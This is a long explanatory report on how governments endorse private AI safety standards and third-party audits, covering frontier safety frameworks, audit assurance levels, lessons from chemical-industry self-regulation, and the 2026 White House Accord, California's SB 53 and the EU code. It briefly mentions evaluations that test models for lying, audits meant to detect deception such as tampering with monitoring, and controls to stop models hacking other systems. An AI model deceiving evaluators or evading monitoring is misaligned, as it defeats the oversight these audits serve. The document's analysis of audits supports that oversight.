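# Government endorsement of private AI safety standards and third-party audit schemes

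## Private AI safety standards, audits and what official endorsement means

Government endorsement of private AI safety standards is any official act that gives added standing to rules and checks devised by private bodies for AI developers. Industry groups, standards organisations and the developers themselves write the rules, and outside firms and non-profits check whether developers follow them. Most of this activity concerns frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Endorsement can range from public praise to a legal benefit for certified companies. It took two very different forms in September 2026, when executives of six companies signed the White House Accord, a pledge to use outside auditors that has no legal force (National Law Review, *Trump’s AI Accord*), and California adopted two laws on AI auditors (Jefferson Public Radio,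 *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

### Standards, frameworks, evaluations and audits

A standard sets out what a company has to do. Miles Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, uses the word for a detailed and mutually agreed account of what counts as safe and secure enough, comparable to the limits on contaminants in food. A formal "technical standard" is a document that a standards organisation has codified. Brundage says these documents are often paywalled and few people read them, so an industry can have many of them and still not agree on how safe is safe enough.

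A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on severe risks. It names the dangerous capabilities the company will test for and the protections it will add once a model has them. For example, OpenAI's framework sets a "High" threshold for biology, which a model reaches when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company commits to hold such a model back until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve published frameworks in the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Nine contained capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development. All twelve explained how the company would revise the document, which is sensible in a fast-moving field but also allows companies to change the thresholds they set for themselves.

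An evaluation is a test, usually of a model. The tester gives the system questions or scenarios and analyses its responses to find out what it can do or to catch behaviour such as lying, as NPR explained in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make such results informative outside the test setting.

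*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, in order to assure others that the organisation's information is accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. An auditor may run evaluations, read decision records, interview staff, or verify particular claims, such as how much computing power went into a training run.

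Confusing an evaluation with an audit can leave risks undetected. Brundage and colleagues describe "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about one part of it. The auditor may find that a flagship chatbot behaves well but overlook an internal research model with wider permissions. The company may loosen a filter a week after the test. Or the public interface may be secure while the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, are stored on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could copy them and then run the model without safeguards.

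*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) attributes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, largely to failures in how the parts of the system worked together, including control software that went into service without adequate review. Aerospace audits normally require outside auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from the level where a fault could occur, so checking for a fault of the whole system requires testing the whole system. Work called an "AI audit" often lacks these features. The paper cites a count in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

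### Who does what in a private scheme

Forestry shows how the roles fit together. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a private body, writes a forestry standard. A timber company that wants the FSC label hires a certifier, which inspects the forest and decides whether the company meets the standard. A separate organisation, Accreditation Services International, checks that the certifiers are competent. McAllister (2014), in *Harnessing Private Regulation*, a study of how public regulators use private rules and inspectors, counted 33 accredited FSC certifiers in 2013. Certifiers have lost their accreditation after such checks, and forestry operations have lost their certificates.

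The FSC is the standard-setter, the certifier is the auditor, Accreditation Services International is the accreditor, and the timber company is the company being audited. None of this needs a government, but a government could write the FSC's rules into law, approve the accreditor, or buy only certified timber.

In frontier AI, the developer is in the timber company's position, and the other roles are only partly filled. There are groups that write standards and organisations that evaluate models, but the developer usually decides whether outsiders get access and on what conditions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes evaluation as still relying on the goodwill of a few companies, which either opt in or commission and pay for the work themselves. Accreditation is the weakest part of the system. In September 2026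 the Federation of American Scientists was still calling for a body to accredit and fund evaluators. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argued that safety claims rested entirely on the companies' own tests or on vendors the companies had selected.

### The private schemes of late 2026

Developers contribute through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and which Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum called itself an "industry-supported non-profit" in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). Its *Publications* page lists briefs and technical reports on thresholds, capability tests and mitigations, with 2026 additions on cyber risk, incident reporting and security for AI agents. These documents describe what member firms do or regard as good practice. For example, *Third-Party Assessments* (2025)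 explains how outsiders can support a developer's two-stage review, first of a model's dangerous capabilities and then of the measures against them. It recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", which gives the firm considerable discretion.

The AI Evaluator Forum hosts AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard that evaluators wrote for their own work. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, works at the research non-profit Transluce. AEF-1 covers how evaluations are conducted but does not define what makes a model safe. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), it calls for at least open-ended query access to the model and ideally access to its internals. Evaluators must also have enough time and computing power to explore, and control over scope, methods and how results are presented. Brundage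 and colleagues add that an evaluator's pay may not depend on the findings and that evaluators must disclose financial dependence.

Critics doubt that this secures independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 requires disclosure when a competitor owns the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. The standard can also do little about an evaluator who goes easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. In September 2026, before this critique appeared, the AI Evaluator Forum had called for stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside a developer. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), rules out ownership by frontier companies and other significant business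 with them.

The international standards bodies work at a more general level. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the policies, responsibilities, risk assessment and review that make up a company's AI management system. A bank or a hospital can be certified against it as readily as a frontier developer, so a certificate is weak evidence on whether a particular model could help someone build a weapon. ISO/IEC (2024) also issued TS 25058, guidance on evaluating the quality of AI systems. In 2025 the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) outlined a "zero draft" of a high-level standard on AI testing. It planned to pass the draft on to the standards bodies and keep no more influence over the result than an ordinary contributor to a national delegation.

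Public bodies also publish guidance for private evaluators. In July, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union issued its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), intended partly for third-party evaluators. Other researchers have assessed the developers' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

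This material includes a fair amount on how to test a model and who may test it, but very little on what result is good enough. Even the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in the passages METR reproduces, has each signatory define its own risk tiers. An auditor can therefore often confirm that a company kept its promises without being able to say whether they were adequate.

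### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

The most developed plan for turning scattered evaluations into audits is *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026. It was written by people from more than two dozen organisations, including the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works. It argued that frontier AI auditing, as it defined the term, did not yet exist. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, contracts were confidential, and assessments were snapshots that soon went out of date.

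Under the proposal, auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, information security failures, and harms that arise when people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. For each, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practice with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The audit would examine the whole organisation, including models the public never sees, computing hardware and how the company makes safety decisions. Conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed. If an audit covered one version of a model with one set of filters, the certification would be flagged or downgraded after a material change to either, until the auditor had looked again.

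Audits differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues grade them by AI Assurance Level (AAL), which describes how much confidence a reader can place in the auditor's conclusion. An auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor, so the level is not a safety score. The cost figures are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor can examine | What could still go unnoticed |
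|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through query access, with a few internal documents | Gaps between paperwork and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Key systems in more depth, training and decision records, staff across the company | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
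| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full, and any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice | Evasion methods unknown even to well-resourced experts |

The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 matters most to a sceptical outsider, because from AAL-3 upwards the auditor also tries to detect deception. At the lower levels, the auditor can find mistakes and sloppiness but assumes that the company is not actively lying. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They judged AAL-3 very difficult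 and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought heavy investment might make both achievable during 2027.

Brundage and colleagues argue that private firms should do the auditing because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and to adapt as fast as the models change. They also want to avoid concentrating power over AI in one institution, and a government that already regulates AI and enforces the rules would gain still more control if it ran every audit. But they reject a purely private system because audits without public supervision could become what they call "compliance theater". Under their proposal, governments would set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent or misleading work. The proposal follows American financial auditing, where private firms examine the accounts of listed companies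 and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal, oversees the firms.

The argument about capacity is a stronger objection to a government monopoly on audits than to government testing. Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American AI institutes with finding safety problems before release, which the developers then addressed. Several authors work for organisations that already assess frontier models, including METR and Apollo Research, and that would probably have a role in the system the paper recommends. The larger gap, which the authors acknowledge, is the lack of a standard to audit against. Existing laws mostly require a company to have some safety policy, and the paper recommends no particular route to a more demanding standard.

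### Weak and strong endorsement

Private schemes are limited because companies can stay out or leave. McAllister gives the example of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, which has thousands of participating companies but rarely, if ever, expelled a member in its first twenty-five years. She examines what happens when a government "harnesses" such private regulation by deliberately building it into a public regime, and she distinguishes weak harnessing from strong.

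In weak harnessing, the government rewards a private activity that is useful to it but not essential. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, reduces penalties for violations that a company finds through its own environmental audits. In strong harnessing, the private activity replaces a public one, and the regime cannot work unless the private body does its job. McAllister identifies three strong forms.

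One method is incorporation, in which an agency refers to a private standard in a regulation and so makes its contents binding. By 2013, US federal regulations had incorporated more than 9,500 private standards. The agency saves money and draws on outside expertise. But it may adopt rules from a process in which industry outvotes consumer advocates, and because many of the standards are under copyright, citizens may have to buy the text of the law. A regulator that wrote AEF-1 into its rules for evaluators would be using this method.

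Governments can also back self-regulation by individual firms or by an industry body. US food-safety rules require processors to identify the hazards in their own production and the points where they can control them, and officials then review the processors' plans and inspect their plants. The nearest AI equivalent is California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The 1965 law that created Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, relied instead on a hospital industry body, the Joint Commission, and treated any hospital it accredited as meeting the federal conditions. Congress ended the Commission's automatic status in 2008 and made it apply for approval, because of concern that the health department lacked the power to oversee the arrangement.

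The remaining form is third-party verification, in which the government approves private inspectors, directly or through an accreditor, and companies hire one to show that they comply with a public standard. McAllister studied eight such federal programmes, including ones for imported food, medical devices and organic produce. In six, companies that wanted to show compliance had to use a third party. California's new law on "independent verification organizations" borrows from this approach.

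McAllister calls the backing of self-regulation "public endorsement", but she also describes Congress as endorsing the use of private standards. The AI debate requires a wide sense of endorsement that covers all these forms, as well as official approval with no reward attached. The White House Accord is an example of such approval, and it falls short even of weak harnessing.

Her distinction applies imperfectly to AI because it depends on whether a private activity replaces a public one, and the United States has little public inspection of frontier developers to replace. This makes it easier for the government to start relying on private auditors, but probably harder to supervise them, because a government that has never inspected these companies has few people who can tell a good audit from a bad one.

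What endorsement can achieve for a private AI scheme depends first on what it adds to the reasons companies already have to join the scheme and obey it. It also depends on whether the government endorses one scheme or several, since a company with a choice may look for the easiest. Finally, it depends heavily on the terms: how demanding a scheme must be to qualify, who chooses and pays the auditor, and what the government does when a scheme or an auditor fails.

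## How endorsement changes a company's reasons to join and comply

Companies often join private schemes that no government has endorsed, and the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows why. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of the public with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990 (King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000). Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another, so a careless company's accidents hurt the reputations of careful companies too. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The industry also wanted to avoid government intervention (Lenox, *The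 prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, 2004).

Joining a scheme and complying with it are separate decisions. A company with poor practices may join to hide among better ones, which economists call adverse selection. After joining, it may complete the paperwork without paying for the changes the scheme requires, which they call moral hazard. Endorsement affects both decisions and can increase membership without making any member safer.

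### What endorsement can add

A certificate helps a developer only if outsiders believe it. A hospital buying an AI system, or an insurer pricing a policy for its developer, can rarely tell a thorough audit from a lenient one. Hiring a private certifier does not solve this problem. Johnston argues in a Harvard working paper that companies share an incentive to conceal bad news and exaggerate good news, and that the certifier's own credibility needs explaining too. A government can help by examining the standard and the auditors and publicly approving them. Customers and insurers then do not have to check for themselves, and the certified developer may win more sales or pay lower premiums.

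The value of this signal depends on how carefully officials check the scheme. If they approve it without examining it, outsiders learn nothing new, though they may think they have. Customers also have to care about the result. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how far to comply based on their customers' preferences, how closely the customers monitored them and what penalties they expected. Two firms with the same certificate could therefore behave quite differently.

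Endorsement can also help companies and buyers settle on one scheme. A company may be willing to join whichever scheme its rivals join, but hesitate because it does not know which one they will choose. Competing labels also confuse buyers. Scholars Strategy Network's *How to Design Effective Non-State Certification Systems to Harness Markets* argues that the spread of environmental and social labels limits the effect of each, and proposes a single name that all the worthwhile schemes could share. If a government names one scheme, buyers have one label to learn, auditors can invest in one method, and each company can expect its rivals to bear similar costs. This raises uptake but does not directly affect how strict the scheme is. Companies can just as easily settle on a weak scheme, and their investment in it then makes a better one harder to introduce. The effect on uptake is also weaker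 if the government endorses several schemes.

A more tangible incentive is a legal or commercial benefit, such as a smaller fine, fewer inspections, protection in court or access to public contracts. Under Mexico's Clean Industry Program, for example, a certified company can delay inspections and possible fines (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011). Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowers fines for self-reported violations by reducing the "gravity" part of the fine, which reflects how serious the violation was. A company that found the problem through systematic self-auditing can avoid that part entirely, while one that found it another way gets a 75% reduction.

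Such a benefit is a weaker incentive when companies cannot rely on it or when it excludes the conduct that matters most. Pfaff and Sanchirico, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), report both complaints about the Audit Policy. It was only a guideline for the regulator, so a company that disclosed a violation had no enforceable right to the lower fine. It also excluded repeated violations and any that might cause serious harm, so companies with something serious to disclose had the least reason to come forward.

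Governments can also threaten to regulate if a private scheme fails. Vidovic and Khanna note that regulators in Japan and Europe have used the prospect of stricter rules to encourage companies to join voluntary programmes. The threat has to be believable, which is difficult for a legislature that has repeatedly failed to pass a law. It also has to last after companies sign up, or it gives them no further reason to comply. And if the scheme averts a new law, companies that stayed out avoid that law too, so each has an incentive to leave joining and complying to the others.

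### A small model

A simple model, with numbers assumed for illustration, shows how much an endorsement can achieve. Let s be a scheme's stringency. Membership brings a company a reputational benefit of 2s, because customers think more highly of a tougher certificate. It costs the company s², because each extra demand costs more than the last. The company can join this one scheme or stay out. It joins if 2s ≥ s², which means the scheme's stringency can be at most 2.

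Suppose a government endorses the scheme and the endorsement is worth 3 to any member, perhaps because members pay lower fines. The condition for joining becomes 2s + 3 ≥ s², or (s − 3)(s + 1) ≤ 0, so the company will join at any stringency up to 3.

| Stringency | Cost to the company | Net gain without endorsement | Net gain with endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
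| 3 | 9 | −3 | 0 |

If the scheme keeps its demands at 2, the endorsement does nothing for safety, because the company was already willing to join and do the work. It now gets an extra 3 for doing so. The public gains only if the scheme responds by demanding more.

Nothing in the model makes the scheme raise its stringency. The company's net gain is greatest at a stringency of 1, with or without endorsement, so a scheme run by its members would tend to stay there and keep the reward. Someone else has to raise it, for instance a government that refuses to recognise any scheme below a minimum stringency. The government could also tie the reward to stringency. If the endorsement were worth s, the scheme's stringency, instead of a flat 3, the company would join while 3s ≥ s², and the limit would again be 3. But the company's preferred stringency would rise from 1 to 1.5, because a stricter certificate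 would earn a larger reward.

If a scheme pushes too far, above 3, the company leaves and the scheme loses all influence over it. Scholars Strategy Network reports that in forestry, leading companies in British Columbia and Canada's Maritime provinces withdrew their support for the Forest Stewardship Council after it made its standards much tougher than public rules that were already fairly strict.

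The threat of a law also makes joining more valuable. If a law would cost the company 12, and joining the scheme makes that law 25 percentage points less likely, joining is worth an extra 3. In an industry with many companies, one company's decision might make the law only 5 percentage points less likely. Joining would then be worth an extra 0.6, and the company would accept a stringency of at most about 2.3.

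So far the model assumes that every member complies. Suppose instead that a member can skip all the work and loses its benefits only if an auditor catches it. At a stringency of 2 with endorsement, an honest member nets 3, while a cheat that escapes detection keeps 7. A member does at least as well by complying if the chance of detection is at least four in seven, or about 57%. At a stringency of 3, an honest member nets nothing, so it would stay honest only if detection were certain or the government also fined cheats.

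This qualifies the earlier result. Without endorsement, a scheme with a stringency of 2 would also need to be certain of detecting cheating, so endorsement can improve safety at the same stringency if members stand to lose it when they cheat. Endorsement makes membership more valuable, and a scheme has to divide that added value between asking more of members and making it worthwhile for them to comply.

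### How endorsement can weaken a scheme

Once a certificate brings an official benefit, companies may buy it for that benefit alone. Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, applied this idea to credit ratings, the grades that private agencies give to bonds. From the mid-1970s the agencies prospered even though, in Partnoy's view, their ratings gave investors less and less information. Partnoy argued that they prospered because regulators had written ratings into their rules. A good rating then brought legal advantages whether or not investors trusted it, and the agencies moved from selling information to selling what Partnoy called "regulatory licenses". An executive at Moody's, one of the largest agencies, also called regulators' use of ratings a "chronic sickness" in the business.

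This problem is an instance of the regulatory licence effect, in which companies buy an endorsed certificate for its official benefit, regardless of whether it indicates quality. In the model, if customers stop believing the certificate, its reputational benefit falls to zero. Without endorsement, the company would then refuse any scheme that required anything. With an endorsement worth 3, it joins as long as 3 ≥ s², or up to a stringency of about 1.7, and it gains most from a scheme that requires nothing.

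Not everyone accepts Partnoy's account. The older view was that rating agencies depended on their reputation for accuracy. Partnoy's *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (2017) cites a 2004 article in which Claire Hill defended the agencies as good providers of information. Ratings did broadly correlate with bond defaults. A certificate can therefore bring a legal benefit and still carry some information, and the practical question is whether anyone would pay for it if the benefit ended. Ending the benefit can be hard. Congress ordered regulators in 2010 to remove references to ratings from their rules, but Partnoy found that many remained seven years later.

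Endorsement can also falsely reassure the public. King and Lenox describe how a scheme may act as a "smoke screen". Without a common scheme, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can use those differences to identify the worst performers. Membership makes the companies look alike. After an accident, a member can also cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

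Official praise also gives such a company something to cite when the programme is criticised. In 2002 the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg formally recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives on health, safety and the environment. When Lenox presented evidence that the programme was not working, the industry's representative pointed to this recognition, the Duke Chronicle reported in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The programme did not yet require members to obtain outside certification. A programme can also reassure the public without reducing the danger. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) reports research suggesting that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern about the dangers of chemical production.

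Endorsement could also displace a stronger law. McAllister notes that industries sometimes write private rules to pre-empt public ones, and a legislature that has endorsed those rules can claim to have dealt with the problem. In *Private Environmental Governance*, Vandenbergh (2013) finds that some private rules add standards where the law has none or help enforce the law, while others undermine support for it. Congress passed no major environmental statute between 1991 and 2012, while private governance came to play an important role. By the end of that period, American companies were spending over $500 million a year on private environmental investigations connected with commercial deals, more than the budget of the EPA's enforcement office. It is hard to tell how much private rules made up for the lack of new statutes and how much they contributed to it.

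Responsible Care offers some evidence that a voluntary programme need not displace regulation. Quality Digest reports that 87% of the programme went beyond US regulatory requirements in 1988 and only 25% did by 2002, because the law had caught up. The programme did not stop regulation, though regulation might have gone further without it. The risk is more direct when the endorsement itself changes the law. A statute that protects certified companies from lawsuits removes an existing pressure on them as soon as it takes effect, while any gain in safety depends on how good the scheme turns out to be.

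### Responsible Care, a scheme without sanctions

When King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, it required members to make an effort but not to achieve specific results. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could in principle have complied by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed themselves each year and submitted the results, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any members.

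King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the reports on toxic releases that US factories above a certain size must file with the EPA. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that estimate. The sample included 130 Responsible Care members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were larger and better known than other firms, and owned about a third of the plants.

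Members were also dirtier than other firms in the same lines of business, as adverse selection would predict. After joining, they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The difference was small, about a ninth of the usual variation in firms' yearly improvement. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, a test that relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They therefore urged caution about saying that the programme did harm, but were more confident that it had not helped members improve faster than non-members.

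The comparison with non-members may hide the programme's main achievement. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, the comparison would understate the programme's benefits, but membership would also have relieved companies of pressure, which is a weakness of the scheme. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, and so appeared dirtier than they were.

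Evidence on accidents offers a stronger reply to the pessimistic reading. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. Because companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, the researchers needed a factor that would affect that choice without directly affecting accidents, and they used the regulatory pressure firms faced over pollution. By this method, Responsible Care prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which compares members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, about a fifth as many. Even the smaller figure implied savings of $180 million a year. The larger one should be treated with caution, because a firm under pressure over pollution might also improve its safety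 at the same time.

The same two researchers found the opposite for pollution in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), which covered 3,278 plants over the same years and again accounted for companies choosing whether to join. Plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants owned by non-members. Self-interest may explain the contrast. An explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If an AI scheme worked similarly, developers would take more care to prevent failures that would immediately embarrass them than harms that build up slowly elsewhere.

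The industry later tried to repair the programme by adding outside verification and a system for disciplining members, changes that King says the study by King and Lenox helped bring about. King also says later research seemed to show a positive effect, finding that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste.

Direct tests of the new certification requirement are less encouraging. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Certification became compulsory for members in 2005 and, on average, had no discernible effect on their emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on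 accidents. A likely reason is that an auditor who checks management procedures can confirm that a company follows them without checking whether it pollutes less. Audits of developers' safety frameworks could have the same weakness, since developers also set their own thresholds.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the private body through which US nuclear operators inspect one another. The Institute had twice given its assessment of a member to the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Joseph Rees, who studied the Institute and judged it highly successful, called the Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The comparison supports the idea that private schemes need public sanctions behind them, but it does not isolate the effect of those sanctions, because the nuclear industry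 also had fewer companies and regulation had reduced the competition between them.

### Self-policing with a regulator watching

Government involvement alone does not change companies' behaviour. The EPA's 33/50 programme of the 1990s asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals, with no legal reward for joining and no penalty for staying out. Releases fell, but Vidovic and Khanna found that participation was not associated with the decline. The White House Accord also relies on voluntary public promises.

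Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 and asked which of those that had promised to police themselves went on to improve their compliance. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators kept them and their competitors under close surveillance, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel had earlier found that plants were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently been inspected.

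These findings complicate the case for threatening companies into a scheme. Close surveillance and explicit threats both put pressure on companies, but they had different effects on whether plants kept their promises. Perhaps a company that signs under threat does so only to be left alone, while one that expects regular inspections has a continuing reason to keep its promises. But regulators do not choose at random which plants to watch or threaten, so differences between the plants may explain some of the result.

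Plants with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence. On a pessimistic reading, endorsing self-regulation mostly rewards companies that would have behaved well anyway and has the least effect on those that most need to change.

Self-policing can do some good alongside enforcement. In work on a federal self-policing programme, Toffel found that plants that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. An agency with few inspectors could therefore spend less time on plants that keep their promises and more on those with poor records.

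Toffel also found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of the plants that had made the commitment. This is a sensible use of inspectors if the commitments are genuine, but it weakens the surveillance that made plants more likely to honour them. An agency that offers lighter inspection as a reward would need to keep enough unannounced checks to notice when a company stops honouring its commitment. The US government would have to start inspecting frontier AI companies before it could offer them this reward.

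## Official backing for developers' own safety frameworks

Governments have backed the safety commitments that frontier developers write for themselves in three main ways. In September 2026, the White House approved a page of voluntary promises. California passed a law, SB 53, that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union approved a common code of practice, which companies can sign to show compliance with its AI Act. The arrangements differ most in who decides how much a company must do and what the company loses if it falls short.

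| | White House Accord | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the content | The companies, under four shared headings | Each developer, on ten topics listed in the law | Independent experts wrote the code; each signatory sets its own risk tiers |
| Who can change it | The companies | The developer, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days | The EU's AI Office organises reviews of the code; signatories update their own frameworks |
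| Outside checks | An auditor or evaluator the company hires | None required, but the developer must describe how it uses third parties | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| What happens on breach | No penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines for breaking the AI Act, but none for breaking the code itself |

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company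 xAI is now part of SpaceX. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. Both companies, however, belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

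1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that problems are fixed.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
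4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The phrase "operating as intended" is the weak point, because the company decides what it intends. An auditor could truthfully report that a lax control works as the company designed it. The wording also lets a company choose an evaluator instead of an auditor, so a few tests of one model might be enough. The findings go to the company's board, and none of the four commitments mentions publishing them. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. The Accord leaves standards to later meetings among the signatories.

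The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that those meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. Competitors who agree on a demanding safety standard may also be agreeing to slow down together, so a vague standard is legally safer for them, though worse for everyone else.

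Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be policing each other, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). Companies have some reason to watch their rivals, since one company's accident can damage the reputation of all of them, as the Bhopal disaster did in the chemical industry. But the Accord gives them no right to inspect one another and no way to expel anyone. A review by the law firm Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), found no formal enforcement mechanism. On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, nothing the government had released by then gave the task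 force a role in enforcing the pledge.

Supporters see the Accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg said it was significant that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to several layers of audits and reviews. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balanced regulation against the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

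The critics have the stronger case on the September text. The signatories were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before, so for those items the Accord approved existing behaviour and offered no reward for doing more. It might still matter as a warning, because it says that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time", and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring says contains many of the same principles. But Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, so the warning is hard to believe while he is in office.

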